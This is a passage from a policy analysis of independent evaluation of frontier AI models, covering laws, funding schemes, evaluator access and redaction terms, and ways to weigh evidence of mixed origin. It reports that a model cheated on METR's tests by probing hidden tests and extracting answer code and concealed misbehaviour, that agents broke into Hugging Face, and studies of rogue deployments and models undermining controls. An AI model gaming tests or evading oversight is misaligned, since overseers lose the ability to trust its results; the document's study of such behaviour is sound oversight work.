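|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if they have signed, with two exceptions | Independence and suitable qualifications |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Competence and financial independence from frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | No | Expertise, independence and documented methods, to earn a state designation |
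| California AB 1405 | No | Registration with the state by 2029 |
| White House accord | Only as a voluntary promise | Independence from the company |

The EU code lets a developer that has signed it skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the code's process. The second is when it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether its model is safe enough to qualify, which is part of what an outside evaluator would check. The developer also appoints the evaluator.

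Illinois law has the strictest wording on money, but if the developer pays for the yearly audits, "financially independent" must at least allow an audit fee, and perhaps the same fee every year. The law also does not designate an authority to approve auditors. Its effect may depend on whether regulators and courts treat the prospect of next year's contract as a financial tie.

California's SB 813 has a state agency approve "independent verification organizations" but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois's law creates demand for auditors but provides no body to vet them, so the two states' laws would work better together.

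Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations, and a company that passes can use the finding as support in civil lawsuits. Boden and Ozonoff's worry about companies that commission research before anyone sues applies here too. A finding from the pilot could predate a dispute and still exist partly because the company expected one.

The White House accord leaves the most discretion to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or add expertise. That wording leaves open who decides when an assessment is appropriate, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide against one.

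### Companies pay but don't choose

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed that companies pay for verification but not choose who does it. A law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund in advance. One body would decide which organisations were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

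American drug companies already pay fees that support the FDA's review of their products. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested a similar fund for AI. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest. The fund would begin as a voluntary industry project, so a company that disliked the findings could stop contributing, which a legal duty to pay would prevent.

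Besides central payment, the 2026 proposal includes other parts of the Gujarat package. It would set aside part of the fund for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, and the oversight body would inspect a random sample of evaluations. But the administrator would choose evaluators by rotation or competition instead of by lot, and evaluators would get no accuracy bonus. They would earn their fee for following a plan filed before testing, whatever they found. That seems sensible while nobody can say exactly what the right score is, though it rewards care in following the plan more than skill in finding dangerous abilities.

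The proposal also lets an evaluator report insufficient evidence. Suppose Marlow gives its evaluator a version of Marlow 4 that refuses hacking requests and won't supply another. If the evaluator can only pass or fail the model, it may have to pass the model because it has seen no successful break-ins. With the third option, it can report that the test was inconclusive and explain what was missing.

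This works only if a finding of "insufficient evidence" has consequences. If the regulator takes no action, Marlow will prefer that finding to a failure and will withhold any evidence that might lead to a failure. In Gujarat, around 30% of the factories in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could legally close them for it. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories under the old system were among those that didn't file. Kalkar and colleagues leave the consequences to regulators and courts. The simplest rule would require Marlow to apply its costly safeguards until it provides enough evidence that it doesn't need them.

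The proposal's authors work in AI evaluation, and two of them organise their own testing initiative, so they may benefit if the field gets more money. But their argument doesn't depend on their own test results, so readers can judge it without trusting them.

### Scarce experts, security and politics

A fund that assigns evaluators needs enough qualified ones to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and their work was fairly standard. But few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and Kalkar and colleagues say that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. They often share social circles and ideas about risk. Strict rules on past employment and shareholdings would shrink this group further, and choosing at random among three firms that think alike would add little independence.

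Frequent rotation has a drawback too, because each new evaluator must learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years when a client's business takes a long time to learn. Multi-year assignments could also suit AI evaluations, provided the developer can't end them early or decide whether to renew them.

Security is the developers' best argument for keeping some control. Every outsider who works with an unreleased model could leak or lose it, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study by a British defence and security institute, examines the risks of different kinds of access and the measures that might reduce them. Google supported the project, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the concern, since an independent evaluator would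 also want to prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

A developer can use security as an excuse to exclude an evaluator it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body vet evaluators' security and that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes over access. If Marlow refused to let an evaluator use its full harness, it would have to offer an alternative, which the arbitrator could reject. This would take time, a serious drawback when developers release new models every couple of months.

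If developers don't choose their evaluators, somebody else must, and that is often a government. A bill before Congress would have the Commerce Department license evaluators, and an Ohio bill would have the state's attorney general do it. An administration that wanted rapid AI development could license lenient evaluators, and one hostile to a particular company could license that company's critics. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body might need protection from political changes, and admit that nobody yet has a good way to detect political or ideological bias in evaluators.

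Choosing the evaluator by lot would limit this power, because an official who controls the list of qualified evaluators still couldn't decide which of them tests Marlow 4. In Gujarat, the researchers made the random assignments, so neither the factories nor the regulator could choose who did a particular audit. Political pressure could still affect the list, but outsiders can inspect a published list and its entry rules more easily than they can find out why an official picked one firm.

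## Access and the right to publish

Even if Marlow doesn't choose its evaluator, it controls access to Marlow 4. An evaluator that wants more access than the public product gives has to get it from Marlow, which can set terms, including what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that signs no agreement with Marlow can publish whatever it finds, but it sees only what any customer sees.

METR has usually tested models under an agreement with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports in which it tested particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The three without any company involvement all covered DeepSeek models, and one also covered Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of these Chinese models, so an evaluator needs much less from their developers.

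### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its Codex harness and answers to METR's questions about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

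METR wanted to estimate the length of task that Sol completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. But METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol put code into its draft submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR scored the same runs in three ways.

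| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR's usual rule is too harsh if Sol cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting the cheating as success is too generous, because finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

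METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol would not allow fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator therefore reached the conclusion partly from first-party evidence. If a poor harness had lowered OpenAI's scores, the error would carry over into METR's judgement, so the scores and the judgement are not independent pieces of evidence.

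METR says it understood OpenAI's review to be a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. This statement is better evidence of independence than no statement would be, because an evaluator that had given in to pressure could have left it out. The post also reports that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which OpenAI might have preferred to keep private.

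The understanding was informal, however. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI may have been able to block METR's judgement about the Critical threshold, because that judgement relied partly on scores OpenAI had supplied.

A developer's right to block a report does less harm than it seems to if there is only one evaluator. Suppose Marlow would let a neutral tester publish a pass but would block a failure. The reader loses only the chance to see a failure. A published pass still has a likelihood ratio of 16, because the tester would have published it even if Marlow had no right to block reports.

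The harm is greater if Marlow secretly signs agreements with four evaluators and publishes any pass. If their results are independent, the ratio for a reported pass falls to about 5.4, the same as if Marlow had run four versions itself. But if readers know about all four evaluators, see one pass, and correctly assume that Marlow blocked three failures, the ratio is about 0.15, so the model is probably above the threshold. A developer that announces its agreements before testing therefore gives readers some protection, even if it keeps a veto.

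### Silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report

A month before the Sol evaluation, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without needing any company's approval. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

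Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, though a month later it accepted OpenAI's approval of the Sol post. The terms also had a large gap. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public being told, and it could apparently read its private report before giving that approval.

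Suppose ten companies join and five have a serious problem. METR finds the problem at four of the five, and those four leave. The public report then covers the remaining six companies and describes no serious problem at any of them, although one has a problem that METR missed.

For each of the six companies that stayed, the report is as reliable as it would have been if all ten had stayed, since the chance of a hidden problem is one in six either way. But readers will think that METR examined six companies and found nothing, when it examined ten and found serious problems at four. Readers of the real report can apply its findings to the four companies it names, but shouldn't treat those companies as typical of the industry. They also can't draw conclusions about a missing company, because one that left looks the same as one that never joined, and suspicion can't force a company to disclose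 results that readers don't know exist.

The four companies stayed in a report that included some unfavorable findings, so they weren't using their option to withdraw to avoid all criticism. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, which reduced the risk that any one company would look worst.

The example assumes that METR writes the same report whether or not a company might leave, and METR's own account gives some reason to doubt this. METR says that its need for good relationships with companies led it to offer the silent exit and to contest relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any careful editor would cut such claims. Cutting them would bias the report only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and outsiders can't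 check whether it did.

METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was removed without a note. METR stands by those conclusions. Its account of these compromises is fairly credible, because an evaluator that wants to look independent has a reason not to disclose them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

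On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

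Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic's redactions must fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This should discourage Anthropic from hiding something just because it is embarrassing, since METR could tell readers that a redaction had weakened the evidence. The safeguard works only if METR is willing to object, and METR admits that in the spring it was reluctant to contest redactions.

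Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This is a good reason not to be reassured when METR says nothing about a subject, since it may not have looked. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners and is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

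### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. All four are AI research groups, but their tasks and terms differ.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI will limit their access to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI will also choose which employees they can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

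Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (which the agreement calls attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

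Suppose a Marlow engineer mentions to an evaluator that the company ran the break-in test seven times before it reported a pass. Under similar terms, the evaluator would have to find records of the other runs or ask Marlow to confirm them. Marlow could fairly want this rule because an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. A formal statement also commits the company in a way that a casual remark doesn't. But if Marlow refused to confirm the runs and the evaluator couldn't find the records, the regulator would learn only that Marlow had declined to confirm something.

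Transluce has a shorter and narrower assignment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about internal-only models, which may be OpenAI's most capable. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions.

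| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
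| **Staff statements** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff and must attest to what they say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI approves the researchers Transluce can speak to |
| **Public objection** | Can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Can explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Can report refused requests and say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

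METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). METR can set its own priorities within the access the two organisations agree on. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and readers should probably give it less weight than an independent assessment.

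Critics say these agreements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. She also objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

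Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and has set different terms for each assessor. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but anyone can check the terms it criticises.

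OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. It has also described the access as "deep", but Transluce, one of its assessors, agrees with the critics that the access it received is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

A narrow scope can be reasonable, because six weeks may be enough to review one set of tests properly, but readers may take the review as approval of the whole company. Broad access can also produce weak results if reviewers have too little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much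 of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak frankly. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

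Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes he was really fired for warning that researchers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

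OpenAI gives a different account in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It says a thorough investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It generally keeps employment matters private and did not publish details of the violations.

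Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, and OpenAI has an interest in keeping its staff's trust. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, though for less than METR had proposed.

The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe, and may decide to say as little as possible. The researchers warned of this chilling effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI could reduce it without discussing individual cases by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator. Until then, evaluators should give little weight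 to a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff.

### Reviewing the developer's own evidence

An evaluator with more access doesn't necessarily run more tests. Much of METR's work with Anthropic has consisted of reviewing the company's own evidence.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on how its staff used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

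METR could see this problem without testing a model. But a review of this kind can show only that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. The risk might still have been low, as Anthropic said, and finding out would have required better evidence.

A reviewer with private access can also check what a company has left out of the public version. In March, METR read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and assessed Anthropic's redactions (METR, 2026).

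The August risk report shows why this is useful. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

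METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than the private report, though not necessarily false, and an outsider without an agreement could not have discovered the difference.

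METR published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day in November. The study was more than a review, because METR set out to answer its own questions about how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

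Much of the evidence was still first-party. METR based its estimate of 1.9 on an index that Anthropic compiles, so an error in the index would carry over. Staff who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure deserves little weight, and METR had warned in May that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

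Readers can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose this and to describe which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worry METR.

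That is a good reason to hide Anthropic's methods but a weaker one to hide the size of the speed-up. NDTV reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates. Anthropic's interest in the result is hard to judge, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators.

METR sometimes has older evidence of its own to compare with a developer's. When it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it listed the company's evidence and noted that it had already estimated time horizons for several Claude models. Because METR had not made those estimates for the review, they come close to the independent research that Kozinski wanted from expert witnesses. However, the estimates measured how well the models did software tasks, so they could help show what the models were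 too weak to do, but not whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

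## How to weigh results of mixed origin

A regulator assessing Marlow 4 may end up with Marlow's own score, a review that Marlow had to approve, an outsider's critique and an academic study of an older model. The regulator may know where each result came from and still not know how to combine them. One published scheme assigns numbers to different kinds of evidence. Medicine has a system for rating all the evidence on a question together. Several guides for AI evaluators call for disclosure of how a test was run but don't explain how to weigh the results.

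### Numerical credits

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical scheme for rating how well developers have engineered an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools. The scheme does not measure what the agent can do, so applying it to capability evaluations goes beyond its purpose. Assessors rate up to 40 features from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent waits for approval before taking an action with real consequences. They then multiply each rating by a credit that depends on the evidence for it.

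| Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published set of tests that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| Tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

A developer's runs get 0.85 only if they match the exact version under assessment and are consistent with its code. The assessor also repeats a random sample of the runs if it can run the agent. Runs that fail these checks get the same 0.50 as documentation. Marlow's break-in report, which nobody outside the company has checked, would not qualify for 0.85.

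The last two rows are equal because independence doesn't raise the credit. Naik and colleagues reason that the credit measures how strongly someone has checked a rating, while independence is about who checked it. Instead, they require independent tests for the highest of their eight levels, so a developer can't reach it just by doing well on everything else.

The credits are the designers' judgement, and Naik and colleagues call them uncalibrated. Nobody has compared them with how often each kind of evidence turns out to be right. Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents using only code and documentation, so they never applied the higher credits for test runs to a real agent. Multiplying ratings by credits also has odd effects. A strong safeguard that a developer merely describes scores 3 × 0.50 = 1.5, slightly more than an adequate one that the assessor can see in the code,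 which scores 2 × 0.70 = 1.4. The scheme therefore reports the ratings and the evidence separately as well as the combined score.

If a regulator copied AgentStripes and multiplied Marlow 4's 15% completion rate on the break-ins by 0.85, the result would be about 13%, so doubts about Marlow's honesty would make its model look safer. Multiplication works in AgentStripes because a low rating is the cautious answer when nobody has shown that a safeguard exists, but for a dangerous ability, the cautious answer is a high score. A discount should instead reduce how far the result moves the regulator's belief, as a lower likelihood ratio does. The right discount depends on how many runs Marlow could choose from, which a single credit for all developers can't take into account.

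### Rating all the evidence on a question

Medicine's GRADE system, which Cochrane's reviewers use, starts with a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes in older patients. A panel gathers the relevant studies and rates its confidence in their combined answer as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low.

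The panel can lower the rating for five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, disagreement between studies, too little data, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and a mismatch between what the studies tested and what the panel wants to know. It can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large.

The panel can consider a sponsor's interest when it looks for flawed methods or missing studies, but not as a separate reason to lower the rating. However, Lundh and colleagues found that the standard checks on method could not explain why company trials favour the company, so a panel that relied on those checks alone could trust company evidence too much.

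However, GRADE has an advantage over a fixed credit because it rates the evidence for each answer, not each source. The same trial can therefore be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. For example, a careful test of last year's model may be excellent evidence about that model but poor evidence about its successor.

### Disclosure without a score

Guides for AI evaluators mostly tell them what to report. STREAM, a 2025 standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, and how they elicited the model's best performance. Following the standard makes a result easier to judge, but the result can still be wrong.

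OpenAI's playbook lists six things a report should cover: the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as contamination. Marlow's report would have been much better if it had followed this list. But the list doesn't include who paid for the evaluation, who chose the evaluator or who could have blocked publication.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It does not cover expert assessments, studies of whether AI helps people do a task better, or the interpretation of results. That is reasonable for a guide to automated testing, but much of the evidence on biological weapons comes from those assessments and studies.

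The industry's guidance treats public reporting and outside assessment separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) covers biological evaluations and recommends that public reports describe a test's design and give one example question, with any dangerous details removed. The forum's later *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessors need independent judgement. It also distinguishes assessors who check the developer's evidence from those who apply their own methods, and a reader needs to know which kind of assessment took place.

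Anyone who wants to turn such details into a score should set the weights before seeing the results, because a company that dislikes a result could otherwise lower the weight of its source. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) requires anyone who combines its framework's ratings into a summary to set the weights in advance. It provides no default weights because the right ones depend on the decision.

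### Do current models help people make biological weapons?

The simplest scheme ranks results by source. Suppose a regulator always prefers uncommissioned results to commissioned ones, and commissioned results to the developer's own. The regulator then asks whether current models help people make biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons of these kinds. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher.

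Hong and co-authors ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

Two outside groups have examined Anthropic's evidence. SecureBio published a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report and by October was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the next report, from August, according to CNA. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* used only public evidence about another Anthropic model.

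| | What it examined | Who could select or suppress | Age | Producer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's finding** | Opus 5.5, against both thresholds | Anthropic | September 2026 | Against admitting the lower threshold, but in favour of staying below the higher |
| **Hong trial** | Novices doing laboratory work | The researchers, within a plan registered in advance, and any funder with a say over publication | Models from mid-2025 | AI companies would prefer to see no effect; researchers may want a striking one |
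| **SecureBio's reviews** | Anthropic's evidence and reasoning | Anthropic must approve publication | Risk reports that predate Opus 5.5 | SecureBio may want more access, but its mission gives it reason to look for danger |
| **LessWrong review** | Public evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Its authors, though Anthropic chose what to make public | A 2026 model, but not Opus 5.5 | Unclear, though it argues for more outside assessment |

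The ranking would lead the regulator to prefer the trial to Anthropic's finding, at least if no AI company had commissioned the trial. The regulator would then conclude that AI gives novices no clear help, even though the developer of a much newer model says the model can significantly help people with only slightly more training. In this case, distrusting the developer would make the regulator less cautious.

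The two results don't really conflict. The trial tested older models with novices, and doing its laboratory tasks is different from making a weapon. Its sample was also small for such a rare outcome. The percentages correspond to four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from those figures puts the AI group's completion rate between about a fifth of the other group's and nearly three times it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain those differences.

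A GRADE panel would probably begin with high confidence because the trial was randomised, then lower it for the small number of successes and the mismatch with current models and real weapons. AgentStripes would have required a new assessment by now, because its results lapse with each new release of an agent. Either approach would be more useful here than a ranking based only on the source.

### One developer, two interests

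Ranking results by source also gives equal weight to both parts of Anthropic's finding, that Opus 5.5 reached the lower threshold and that it stayed below the higher one. The first part is more credible because admitting it went against the company's interest.

The admission that Opus 5.5 reached the lower threshold may be weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic had already treated several earlier models as having reached it, so doing the same for one more may have had little downside for the company. Anthropic also sometimes applies safeguards when it is unsure, so the finding could partly reflect caution rather than measured capability.

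Other admissions also mix candour and selection. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic said the cases were evidence of capability but did not show that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. It did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

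These cases are the only evidence here that comes from real use instead of a test. But Anthropic chose them as some of the most notable it had found, and there is no comparison with what the same scientists could have done without Claude. Because the users were working scientists, the cases also provide little evidence about novices. Ranking evidence by source would put these cases last because they come from the developer, without accounting for their value or their more specific faults.

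Similarly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report that SecureBio is reviewing revealed that contractors had held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while its bioweapon filters were off. The disclosure is believable because it is embarrassing, but the regulator can use it only to assess Anthropic's safeguards, not what its models can do.

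### How independent the reviews are

SecureBio should be well placed to judge Anthropic's reasoning, because it specialises in biology and has seen more than the public has. It says it never takes funding that depends on its results and that it controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so they can identify confidential information to remove.

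But Anthropic can also refuse to let SecureBio publish. It allowed the pilot review to appear, but we don't know whether it would allow a much more critical one. According to CNA, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review, which is welcome but also gives SecureBio something to lose.

SecureBio may also be reviewing tests that it helped to write. An online summary titled *SecureBio* lists three automated evaluations that SecureBio co-developed and that Anthropic used on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One tests whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. There is nothing wrong with helping to write a good test, and few organisations have the expertise. Anthropic requires evaluators not to hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but an evaluator could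 meet both conditions and still overlook a flaw in a test it helped to write.

The LessWrong review would come first in the ranking because it needed nobody's permission. It agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the higher threshold. But the reviewers ran no tests and relied on evidence Anthropic had published, so their agreement adds little support for Anthropic's conclusion.

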